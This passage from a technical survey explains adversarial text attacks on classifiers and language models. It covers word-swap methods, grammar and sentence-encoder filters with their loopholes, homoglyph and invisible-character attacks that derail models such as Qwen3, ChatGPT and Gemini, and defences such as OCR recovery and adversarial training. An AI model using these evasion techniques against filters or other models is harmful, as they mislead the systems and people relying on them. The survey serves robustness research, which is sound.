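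BAE, an attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and takes a language model's 50 most likely predictions for the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that these predictions can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the attack hides "good" in "the food was good", the model may well predict "bad", which also fits. BAE therefore also uses a sentence encoder to compare the whole altered text with the original. It can also insert new words next to existing ones.

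BERT-Attack leaves the original word in the sentence and uses BERT's most likely predictions for that position as candidate replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues illustrate the reason with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" in should make the predictions closer to it in meaning. Leaving the word in also takes less computation, because a single run of BERT gives predictions for every position.

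BERT can still predict antonyms when it sees the original word, so on sentiment tasks BERT-Attack removes known antonyms with a dictionary. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the attack has to combine predictions for each piece. TextAttack's version uses 48 predictions per piece, which gives a two-piece word 48² = 2,304 possible replacements. The attack keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most probable.

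CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, hides words as BAE does but can make three kinds of edit anywhere in the text:

- Replace swaps one word for another, such as "fantastic" for "amazing".
- Insert adds a word, turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend".
- Merge replaces two neighbouring words with one, such as "New York" with "York".

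CLARE selects candidates by threshold rather than taking a fixed number. A word qualifies if the model gives it a probability above k in the blank and the edited text's USE similarity to the original is above ℓ. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's values as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Since the probabilities for one blank add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can exceed 0.005, and usually far fewer will. Like the attacks that never change the same word twice, CLARE makes at most one edit at each position.

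Yoo and Qi compare the two main sources of replacement words. Words from counter-fitted vectors tend to be synonyms but can make the text incoherent, because the vectors ignore context. Words from masked language models keep the text coherent but may change its meaning. The comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues supports the point about coherence. On Yelp, TextFooler added an average of 1.23 grammatical errors to each text it edited successfully, compared with 0.27 for BERT-Attack and 0.25 for CLARE. TextFooler also changed more words, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

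GAversary, the attack mentioned earlier from Singh, Brownlee and Elawady's *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), combines the two sources. It uses counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but hides the original word and searches for replacements based on up to four words on either side. This loses much of the benefit of counter-fitting, because the search no longer starts from the word being replaced, whose synonyms should be the candidates. One example in the paper changes "green grapes are very tasty" to "green apples are highly tasty".

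GAversary also has no limit on part of speech or similarity. In its best result, it cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, but GAversary changed almost twice as many words. Some of its advantage may come from its looser rules rather than its search.

### Candidates from words in context

SemAttack separates a word's senses without a dictionary. It uses BERT, which computes a different vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of a set of common words and stored the vector of every occurrence. To replace a word, the attack computes its vector in the sentence being attacked, finds the stored occurrences with the nearest vectors, and allows the words that appear often enough among them.

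One method finds replacements by comparing vectors for individual uses of a word. It assumes that uses with similar vectors have similar meanings, as older methods assumed for whole words. For "experienced" in "hire experienced sales rep", the nearest neighbours include "skilled" and "trained", while for "what I've experienced here" they include "encountered" and "saw". The method should handle "poor" in "poor service" better than a single vector for every use of "poor" can, but it has no list of antonyms to prevent it from replacing "good" with "bad". Because it needs no dictionary, it also works in other languages, and Wang and colleagues tested it on Chinese.

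### Filters for grammar and context

Most attacks then filter the candidates further. The simplest filter, like HotFlip's, uses tagging software to check that the replacement has the same part of speech as the original word. This is meant to prevent errors such as "the meal was afford", where a verb replaces an adjective. TextFooler, BAE and the HowNet attack use this filter, although TextAttack's version of BAE lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The filter can't catch a replacement with the wrong sense, such as "broke" for "poor" when "poor" means "bad", because both words are adjectives.

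A language-model filter is meant to remove words that don't fit the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues rank the eight nearest neighbours by their language-model score in context and keep the best four. Because the ranking is relative, the filter keeps four words even if all eight fit badly.

A later, faster version of their attack instead limits how far the logarithm of the probability may fall. Suppose the model gives the original word a probability of 0.02 and the replacement 0.0004. The replacement is 50 times less likely, so the natural logarithm falls by ln 50, or about 3.9, which is within a limit of 4 but exceeds a limit of 3. This version compares each replacement with the original word, not with an earlier replacement. Morris and colleagues expected the stricter rule to make the attack less successful. Their implementation succeeded on 73% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97% in the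 original paper, though the two implementations attacked separately trained models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of filter more directly by adding one to TextFooler. The success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp and from 56.1% to 23.1% on AG News, so more than half of TextFooler's successes had depended on words that the filter rejected as unlikely. The remaining texts were more fluent, with average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, falling from 163 to 90 on Yelp, where the original reviews averaged 52. Grammatical errors barely changed, from 1.23 to 1.21 per text. The filter can't be expected to stop antonyms, since "the food was bad" is as ordinary a sentence as "the food was good".

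A rule that lets any verb replace any other will allow "compares" in place of "compare", and one attack did produce "i can't compares friday". Grammar checkers are meant to catch such errors. Morris and colleagues use LanguageTool, an open-source checker that has thousands of hand-written rules for English, uses statistics to flag unusual word sequences, and uses a language model to find commonly confused words. Their stricter version of TextFooler rejects any edit that adds an error.

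Morris and colleagues found that attacks make some grammatical mistakes far more often than people do. Across 3,115 edited texts, LanguageTool flagged errors like "can't compares" 328 times, against 25 in the originals. Uses of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Grammar checkers of this kind work best on ordinary prose. The MR reviews are all in lower case, with punctuation split from the words, and Morris and colleagues note that this makes some reviews hard for LanguageTool to parse.

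## How does a sentence encoder judge a whole edited text?

Each word replacement can look reasonable on its own even when the text as a whole changes meaning. Many attacks therefore also compare the sentence-encoder vectors of the original and edited texts, and discard the edited text if the similarity is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.8, texts that score 0.81 and 0.99 both pass.

### How researchers train the encoders

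This test only works if texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained an encoder on 74 million sentences from about 11,000 books. The encoder processes a sentence word by word and compresses it into a vector of 2,400 numbers. Two other networks use that vector to predict the previous and next sentences. Sentences that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors, much as words do in ordinary word embeddings.

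The resulting vectors capture topic well but can miss who did what. Kiros and colleagues used them to predict how people would rate the relatedness of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" an average rating of 2.6, but the predicted rating was 4.4.

Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, trained Google's USE on several tasks at once. One resembles skip-thought training, another is predicting replies in conversations, and a third is classifying the sentence pairs in SNLI. USE comes in two versions, both of which produce vectors of 512 numbers:

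- The transformer version computes a vector for each word in its context and adds these up. Its running time grows with the square of the text's length.
- The averaging version takes the average of the vectors for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words, then passes it through a further network. Its running time grows only in proportion to length, which helps an attack that has to score thousands of edits.

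The transformer version's scores agreed better with human similarity ratings, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.72.

According to *Universal Sentence Encoder for English* (2018), a second paper by the same team, USE converts text to lower case and removes punctuation before encoding it, so edits to capitals or punctuation don't affect the score. For an unknown word, it uses the spelling to pick one of 400,000 spare vectors, more or less arbitrarily. A misspelling such as "taem" would probably get a vector unrelated to that of "team", so USE is poorly suited to judging typos that people can easily read.

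*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted BERT to the same purpose. BERT can compare two sentences accurately by processing them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. Sentence-BERT computes one vector per sentence and compares the vectors, which takes about five seconds.

Sentence-BERT runs the same BERT network separately on each sentence in a pair and averages its outputs, giving vectors u and v. During training, a small classifier receives u, v and the differences between their entries, and predicts whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Training uses the classifier's errors to adjust BERT. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on about a million labelled pairs from SNLI and MNLI in under 20 minutes.

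They then compared several methods on seven datasets of human similarity ratings. The table gives the average rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities.

| How the text's vector is made | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT's output for the marker at the start of the text | 0.29 |
| Average of BERT's outputs, without further training | 0.55 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.61 |
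| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.71 |
| Sentence-BERT, smaller version | 0.75 |
| Sentence-BERT, larger version | 0.77 |

Without the extra training, BERT does worse than a plain average of word vectors. Even the better encoders can give a sentence a high score after an antonym has reversed its meaning.

The right minimum similarity also depends on the encoder. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* applies BERT vectors to a spam email that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". A rewording with the same message has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original, but a string of meaningless letters gets 0.735. With this encoder, a minimum of 0.7 would let gibberish through.

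### BERTScore compares token by token

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a measure that never reduces a text to a single vector. They designed it to evaluate machine translations and image captions. A model such as BERT computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in its context. For each token in the original, BERTScore finds the token in the edited text with the highest cosine, and the average of these best matches is the recall, R. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, P. The final score combines them:

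F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an attack changes "the food was good" to "the food was tasty", and the best matches for the four original words score 0.98, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.85. The recall is their average, 0.94. If the precision is also 0.94, so is F. An optional weighting gives rarer words more influence. If "good" counted three times as much as each of the other words, the recall would fall to 0.91.

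Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b as the average score for a million random pairs of sentences, and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.94 would become 0.14/0.2 = 0.7.

A minimum similarity score that suits USE may not suit BERTScore. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, found that BERTScore generally gave lower scores than USE on the same pairs of texts, and suggested that a minimum of 0.8 for USE might correspond to about 0.5 for BERTScore.

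### What attacks used in 2025 and 2026

Earlier attacks usually relied on USE, although Chiang and Lee note that Yoo and Qi's attack used a small version of BERT trained on similarity ratings. The TextAttack library offers USE, Sentence-BERT and the older encoder InferSent. In 2026, Guo and colleagues still measured similarity with USE, alongside judgements from GPT-4o.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, uses BERTScore instead. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both scored above 0.98. Such high scores are unsurprising because these attacks leave most words unchanged, and BERTScore usually matches an unchanged word almost perfectly with itself.

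Other recent attacks use similarity scores differently. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) stops editing once the text's similarity to the original drops below a minimum. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a language model rate the similarity from 1 to 10.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses cosine similarity only as a first filter during the search, since it takes little compute. The final text must also pass a stricter check that the original and edited texts each follow from the other. With a minimum cosine of 0.85, an attack on a small Gemma model always found a text that passed the first filter and made the model err, but the stricter check rejected 93% of these texts. With a minimum of 0.99, the attack found fewer such texts, but a much larger share of them passed the stricter check.

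### Angular similarity

Some attacks measure the angle between two vectors directly instead of taking its cosine. Angular similarity is

1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle in radians, or equivalently 1 − θ/180 with the angle in degrees. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at a right angle and 0 for opposite vectors. Cer and colleagues found that it matched human similarity ratings better on average than cosine did.

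The same number can be a very different limit on the two scales:

| Minimum | Largest angle if it is a cosine | Largest angle if it is an angular similarity | Cosine equivalent of the angular minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 3.6° | 0.998 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 18° | 0.951 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 36° | 0.809 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 90° | 0 |

Cosine and angular similarity agree at about 0.79. Above that point, the same minimum is stricter for angular similarity than for cosine, and below it, looser. TextAttack's default minimum for USE is an angular similarity of 0.8, while its general default for sentence encoders is a cosine of 0.8. The choice of measure hardly matters at 0.8, but at 0.5 a cosine limit allows an angle of 60 degrees and an angular limit allows 90. TextFooler's code mistakenly omits the division by π, which also changes the limit.

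### Why longer texts can absorb more changes

A simple model shows how a text's length affects the score. Suppose a text has n words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the text's vector is their average. An attack replaces k words. Each new word's vector has cosine c with the one it replaces and is at right angles to all the others.

When the two text vectors are multiplied, each unchanged word contributes 1/n² and each replaced word contributes c/n². The total is (n − k + kc)/n². Both text vectors have length 1/√n, so dividing by the product of their lengths gives

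similarity = 1 − k(1 − c)/n.

If the minimum similarity is 0.98 and the replacements are completely unrelated to the original words (c = 0), k can be at most 2% of n. Four swaps pass in a 200-word text, but none passes in a 20-word text, because a single swap lowers the similarity to 0.95. The table shows how many swaps pass at other settings.

| Minimum cosine for the text | 20 words, c = 0 | 200 words, c = 0 | 20 words, c = 0.7 | 200 words, c = 0.7 |
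|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 66 |
| 0.84 | 3 | 32 | 10 | 106 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 200 |

In this model, the encoder limit is a percentage cap on changed words that loosens when the replacements are close to the originals. If every replacement has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the word it replaces, the whole text's similarity to the original can't fall below 0.7 either, so a minimum of 0.5 for the whole text rejects nothing.

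Real encoders only roughly behave this way. Word vectors aren't all at right angles, and in a transformer, changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it. Still, Morris notes that a single swap affects the score less in longer texts, and some published averages are close to what the formula gives. Guo and colleagues report three sets of results for HQA-Attack, an earlier word-swapping attack. It changed 25.2%, 16.2% and 14.4% of the words, and the average USE similarities were 0.76, 0.85 and 0.87. The formula with c = 0 gives 0.75, 0.84 and 0.86.

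Individual texts can differ more. In a 22-word film review, Morris's attack changed "however" to "still" and "disgust" to "horror". The formula gives a similarity of 0.91 if the replacements are unrelated to the originals, but USE gave 0.96, which corresponds to c = 0.56.

The early attack in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) averages the counter-fitted vectors of all the words in a text and requires the averages for the original and edited texts to be less than 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of average. Neither paper uses a trained sentence encoder for this, although both call the average a "thought vector" and Morris describes the 2018 attack as using skip-thought vectors.

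Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. The 2018 paper therefore adds a language-model test to catch badly formed sentences. Some changes of meaning still passed, such as "responsibility for shooting" becoming "responsibility for filming".

A limit on straight-line distance can be even weaker for long texts, because averaging many different vectors produces a short one. In the simple model, two 200-word texts with no related words are only √(2/200) = 0.1 apart, within the limit of 0.2. TextAttack's version of the attack also sets the limit at 0.2, but its code compares that number with the squared distance, so the distance can reach √0.2, or about 0.45.

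### Encoding only a window around the edit

The usual way to remove the effect of length is to encode only a fixed number of words around each edit. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler and BAE encode a 15-word window, made up of the edited word and seven words on either side, while BERT-Attack encodes the whole text. In the simple model, one unrelated replacement in a 15-word window gives a similarity of 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93, whether the full text has 20 words or 2,000.

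The drawback is that no test covers the whole text. Suppose an attack replaces every eighth word of a 200-word review (25 words) with an unrelated word, and the minimum score is 0.9. Each full window contains only the replacement at its centre, because the next one is eight words away, so every edit passes with 0.93. The whole text would score 1 − 25/200 = 0.875 and fail.

A window can also cut off words that determine the meaning, such as a "not" at the start of a long sentence. Morris chose to encode full texts instead, because both USE and BERTScore were trained on full inputs rather than fragments.

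TextAttack's code has two more gaps. If one step changes several words, the code checks only the window around one of them, and a comment in the code marks this as unfinished. An optional setting gives a perfect score to any text shorter than the window. With a 15-word window, a 12-word film review would pass no matter how the attack changed it.

### Comparing with the original or with the latest version

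Most attacks make their edits one at a time, so they can compare each new version with the original or with the previous version. TextAttack compares with the original by default but allows both.

If each version only has to be close to the one before, small changes can add up, as in the earlier chain from "warm" to "mild" to "weak". Angles obey the triangle inequality, which means that the angle between the first and third versions is at most the sum of the two angles in between. After m steps of at most θ each, the total is therefore at most mθ. A minimum cosine of 0.98 allows 11.5 degrees per step:

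| Steps | Largest possible angle from the original | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5° | 0.98 |
| 2 | 23.0° | 0.92 |
| 4 | 45.9° | 0.70 |
| 8 | 91.8° | −0.03 |

In the worst case, where every edit turns the vector in the same direction, the vector could be more than 90 degrees from the original after eight steps that all pass. Edits to different words usually turn it in different directions, so its angle from the original grows more slowly. In the simple model, replacing one word of a 200-word text with an unrelated word turns the vector by 5.7 degrees. Twenty such steps add up to 115 degrees, but the vector ends up only 26 degrees from the original.

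Gradual drift still has no limit if an attack compares each version only with the previous one. The attack could replace all 200 words one by one, scoring 0.995 each time, and finish with a text whose cosine with the original is 0. If it compared each version with the original, the same minimum of 0.98 would stop it after four words.

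## How is visual likeness between characters measured and used as a limit?

Some edits keep a text's meaning because the new characters look like the ones they replace. For example, most people would read "thé mòvie wås greât" as "the movie was great".

Language models process text as numbers rather than as letter shapes. Computers store each character as a number under a standard called Unicode, in which the Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same in most fonts, is 1072. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into words and fragments from a fixed vocabulary. "Movie" is probably in that vocabulary and "mòvie" probably isn't. A reader can still recognize the altered word, but the model receives a few odd fragments or a marker for an unknown word, which were rare in its training data.

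The limits described so far don't distinguish harmless swaps between look-alike characters from other edits. Edit distance adds 1 whether "a" becomes "à" or "z", and USE gives an unfamiliar spelling a more or less arbitrary vector. An attack that relies on look-alike characters therefore needs a measure of how similar two characters look.

### How VIPER chooses look-alikes

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack VIPER ("visual perturber") in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. Its two settings are a probability p and a character space, which determines each character's look-alikes. VIPER replaces each character with probability p, choosing the replacement at random from up to 20 nearest neighbours in the character space.

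VIPER picks replacements without using the target model, so its results show the average damage from random look-alikes rather than the worst an attacker could do. The setting p fixes the average share of characters that change, not the maximum, and the share of words that change can be much higher. With p = 0.4, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of containing at least one replacement.

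The same p can also produce different amounts of change in different studies. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), which tests a system for finding spoken keywords, replaces characters with probability p. But it defines only ten look-alike substitutions, so even p = 1 changes 67% of the characters.

The limit on visual closeness therefore lies in the character space. Eger and colleagues built three, all restricted to the first 30,000 Unicode characters.

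| Character space | How it finds look-alikes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based | Compares pictures of the characters | "Λ" for "A" |
| Description-based | Matches the characters' official Unicode names | "à" for "a" |
| Easy | Uses one hand-picked accented version of each letter | "ĉ" for "c" |

For the image-based space, a program draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Placing the rows end to end gives a vector of 576 numbers, and characters with similar vectors count as neighbours.

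The description-based space compares characters by their official names and ignores their appearance. The name of "a" is LATIN SMALL LETTER A, and its neighbours are the characters whose names contain the same letter in the same case, such as LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE. This usually finds accented versions of the letter. But it also makes the Cyrillic "и" a neighbour of "i", because "и" is named CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I, even though it looks like a backwards "N" to most English readers.

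The two methods often disagree. Out of 20 neighbours, a character has on average only four or five that appear in both spaces.

### How well people read the altered text

Eger and colleagues asked six university staff and students, all native or near-native speakers of English, to type out the original version of altered sentences. They scored each answer by its edit distance from the original, divided by the length of the longer text.

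The hand-picked accents caused the annotators almost no trouble. They restored 75% of these sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unchanged sentences, and their mistakes were mostly typos and the wrong style of quotation mark. Sentences altered using the image-based and description-based spaces were harder to restore, and errors rose with p. Even at p = 0.8, the annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

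The 93% figure is the share of correct characters, and the share of correct words could be lower. If errors fell at random, about 30% of five-letter words would contain a mistake, since 0.93⁵ is about 0.70. Errors probably cluster in a few hard words, so the true share of words with mistakes is likely to be smaller.

The annotators also knew they were decoding altered text. VIPER keeps the meaning but is not designed to avoid suspicion. A reader can understand "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř" but will see at once that something is wrong.

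People found the image-based space harder than the description-based one, partly because it can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". It also changes digits and punctuation. A reader can work out a strange letter from the rest of the word, but cannot tell from "4,370 cars" that the original figure was 4,320.

### Why pixel vectors pick the wrong letters

Comparing images pixel by pixel depends heavily on where each character sits in its square. In a 3 by 3 grid of pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank, a vertical stroke in the left column is the vector (1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0,0). Moving it one column to the right gives (0,1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0, although the shape is the same. An "L" with its upright in the left column is (1,0,0,1,0,0,1,1,1), which has a cosine similarity of 3/√15, or about 0.77, with the original stroke, so it scores as a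 much better match than the shifted stroke does.

In *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020) tried to make the comparison less sensitive to position and size by using a neural network for image recognition. They drew 4,378 characters, each centred in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and made 320 versions of each with different fonts, sizes, small rotations and specks of noise. They trained the network to identify the character from any of these versions. They then described each character by 1,152 numbers from the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to visual features, and compared these vectors by cosine similarity.

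The network's final layer gave worse neighbours. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer is meant to pick out the single correct character, so it discards information about the next-best matches.

Three volunteers then judged which neighbours of the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters looked similar to them. They accepted 697 from the new method and 572 from the pixel vectors. If every letter had the full 20 neighbours, that would be 67% and 55% of the candidates. The new method is better, but its unfiltered list would still contain many characters that people don't accept as look-alikes. For the attack, Liu and colleagues used only the characters the volunteers had approved.

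### The damage to models, and three defences

Eger and colleagues tested VIPER on several kinds of language software, using look-alikes from the description-based space. Three taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, fell below 60% of their normal score at p = 0.4. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance at just p = 0.1. A classifier of whole comments lost only about 30% at p = 0.9, but its score had less room to fall because the measure used gives 0.5 to a classifier that always picks the most common label.

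People found the hand-picked accents much easier to read than the description-based look-alikes, but the accents did almost exactly as much damage to the models. The damage depended on whether a character was familiar to the models, and very little on how closely it resembled the original.

Eger and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Visual embeddings** feed the model the 576 pixel values for each character, so that "a" and "à" start out with similar vectors. This helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly harmed tagging.
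- **Adversarial training** includes altered text in the training data, here with p = 0.2. At p = 0.5, it raised the score for grouping words into phrases by 17 percentage points.
- **Rule-based recovery** replaces each unusual character with the nearest standard letter or punctuation mark before the model receives the text.

Visual embeddings worked much better when combined with adversarial training. At p = 0.5, the two together improved tagging by about 20 points, compared with 12 for adversarial training alone. At p = 0.9, the phrase-grouping program still reached less than 60% of its normal score.

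Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this test. The training look-alikes came from the image-based space and the test look-alikes from the description-based space, but the two spaces overlap, so the models had already trained on some of the test characters. In their own experiments, they divided the overlapping characters between training and testing. Their image-based classifier, with adversarial training, still lost up to 15% of its accuracy on Yelp reviews. They attribute part of that loss to description-based neighbours that people can't recognise either. Pixel vectors gave about as good a defence as their more elaborate network, even though the network found better look-alikes for attacks.

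Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the hand-picked accents, because each letter had only one replacement, which looked very similar. It slightly harmed unaltered text, since some foreign words and names in English have their own accents. It was less effective than the combined defence against the more varied description-based look-alikes, except in comment classification.

A recovery table can also fail because of a single gap. The table in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) has 47 entries, while Unicode lists 1,861 characters that people could confuse with basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. Documents restored with the short table scored 0.988 out of 1 on one measure of similarity to the originals, but only 31% matched exactly, because the table lacked an entry for the Cyrillic version of capital "I". A person wouldn't notice the leftover letter, but a model still receives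 a different character.

A newer form of visual embedding turns the whole text into a picture. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) feed this picture to a model that can process images. Its accuracy fell much less under misspellings, word changes and visual noise than that of a model with ordinary text input. However, it started from a lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it answered 52.5% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 61.9% for the same base model with text input. Across five benchmarks, the two averaged about the same.

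### Characters that look identical or don't appear at all

At the limit, the edited text looks exactly like the original. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, call an edit imperceptible if it leaves the displayed text unchanged, or changes it so slightly that an average reader wouldn't notice in a common font. They describe four kinds:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
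- Homoglyphs are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as Latin and Cyrillic "a".
- Reorderings store the letters in a different order and add control characters that make the screen display them in the original order. Unicode has these controls because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left.
- Deletions add a character followed by a backspace, which removes it from view but not from the stored text.

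Boucher and colleagues also suggest capping the largest pixel difference between the original and altered texts as displayed, which would be close to the cap used for images. If the difference is zero, a reader can't tell the versions apart, so the correct label has to stay the same, which limits on word counts or vector similarity can't guarantee.

The experiments allowed zero to five injections per attack. One injection can be a single invisible character or homoglyph, a two-character deletion or a ten-character reordering, so attacks with the same number of injections can have very different edit distances. A single injection noticeably reduced the accuracy of a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, on MNLI sentence pairs. With five injections, attacks that aimed for a particular answer succeeded up to 80% of the time. With no injections, the rate was about a third, because one of the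 three target answers was always the correct one.

This budget measures how much effort an attack needs and has little to do with how similar the texts look. A thousand invisible characters are as hard to see as one, and the paper's title contains a thousand of them. With ten injections, the attacks worked about as well as five earlier attacks that make visible changes, and an attacker could add more without changing what readers see.

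Invisible characters had no effect on the sentiment classifier that Boucher and colleagues tested, possibly because its tokenizer discarded them.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It excluded those that displayed a symbol or disturbed the layout, which left 130.

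The simplest defence against invisible characters is to delete them before the model receives the text. Homoglyphs are harder to remove. *Data interference* (2025) summarises Unicode's standard procedures for merging equivalent characters. These procedures merge the two ways of storing "é", but not Latin and Cyrillic "a", which are separate letters that look alike.

Boucher and colleagues' more general defence displays the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on a translation model, and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the quality score for translations of unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition software made mistakes.

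### How newer models cope

Recent language models can often read heavily altered text, but their performance varies widely. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every visible one in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. One invisible character after each visible one reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, from 95.6% to 57.5%, and three reduced it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three.

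Edit distance is a poor guide to what a reader sees. These texts look the same as the originals to a person, but even one insertion per character would exceed any cap on edit distance described earlier. The capital "I" that a recovery table misses, by contrast, has an edit distance of only one.

The inserted characters cause harm partly by breaking words into single letters. To measure this effect separately, Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B each problem as single letters with nothing in between. With extended reasoning off, the model's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, compared with 43.4% when an invisible character followed each letter. Most of the damage therefore came from the extra characters themselves. With reasoning on, telling the model to remove them first raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

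The choice of tokenizer matters too. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 small language models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on look-alike letters, unusual Unicode styles and other changes. All 14 had difficulty with the Unicode styles. One of the most robust models across the tests used a tokenizer that splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so no word can fall outside its vocabulary.

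Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, found that accented characters reduced the performance of document-reading models more than randomly replacing 10% of the characters did. The comparison somewhat favours the accents, because a search algorithm optimised those edits while the other replacements were random.

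A model can score well on altered text without reading it correctly. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known textbook question even after look-alikes replaced nearly all its characters and made it hard for people to read. But when an essential word was missing, the models still answered the standard version of the question, so they seem to have filled the gaps from memory.

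Alexander and colleagues changed a detail in a question and wrote the new detail with look-alike characters. In a classic puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the "8" with a character that looks like a "6". A person would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. They found a successful edit for all 69 text-only questions they tried, changing about three characters on average. They judged for themselves whether the look-alikes were readable and didn't test this on other readers.

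### TextBugger mixes misspellings with word swaps

Attacks can also combine visual edits with other kinds of edits. *TextBugger* ranks the words in a text by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each is removed. Starting with the most important word, it tries five edits on each and keeps the one that most reduces confidence in the correct label.

| Edit | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
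| Insert a space | awful → aw ful | Only in words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | foolish → folish | Never the first or last letter |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | foolish → fooilsh | Only inner letters, in words of more than four letters |
| Substitute a look-alike or a neighbouring key | foolish → fo0lish | None given |
| Replace the word | foolish → silly | One of the five nearest words in GloVe |

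After each edit, the attack compares the whole text with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). If the cosine similarity is 0.8 or below, it stops editing and the attack on that text fails.

This limit is loose for long texts. Under the simple model of text similarity in the previous section, an attack could replace 43 of the 215 words in an average IMDB review with unrelated ones before the similarity fell to 0.8. In tests on three classifiers, TextBugger needed to change only 4% to 7% of the words.

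The word swaps are more likely to change the meaning. *TextBugger* rejects some older word vectors because they place "better" close to "worst", but uncorrected GloVe vectors have the same weakness, as the example of "expensive" and "inexpensive" showed.

In a study with 297 online workers, the workers still gave the correct label to 94.9% of edited texts, compared with 95.5% of unedited ones. They noticed about 30% of the added errors. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and word swaps the hardest. Among look-alike characters, they often caught "0" in place of "o" but seldom "1" in place of "l".

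A spell checker corrected many of the misspellings in *TextBugger*'s attack but fewer than 10% of the word swaps, the lowest rate for any type of edit. On IMDB reviews, spell checking cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's sentiment service and from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's. *TextBugger* notes that an attacker could respond by using more word swaps, which are also the edits most likely to change a review's meaning.

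## How does one attack combine several limits?

*TextBugger* applies one similarity limit to the whole text. Most attacks that swap words apply several limits in a row, and a replacement has to pass them all. TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, is the usual example, and later attacks reused its settings and code.

### One sentence through every filter

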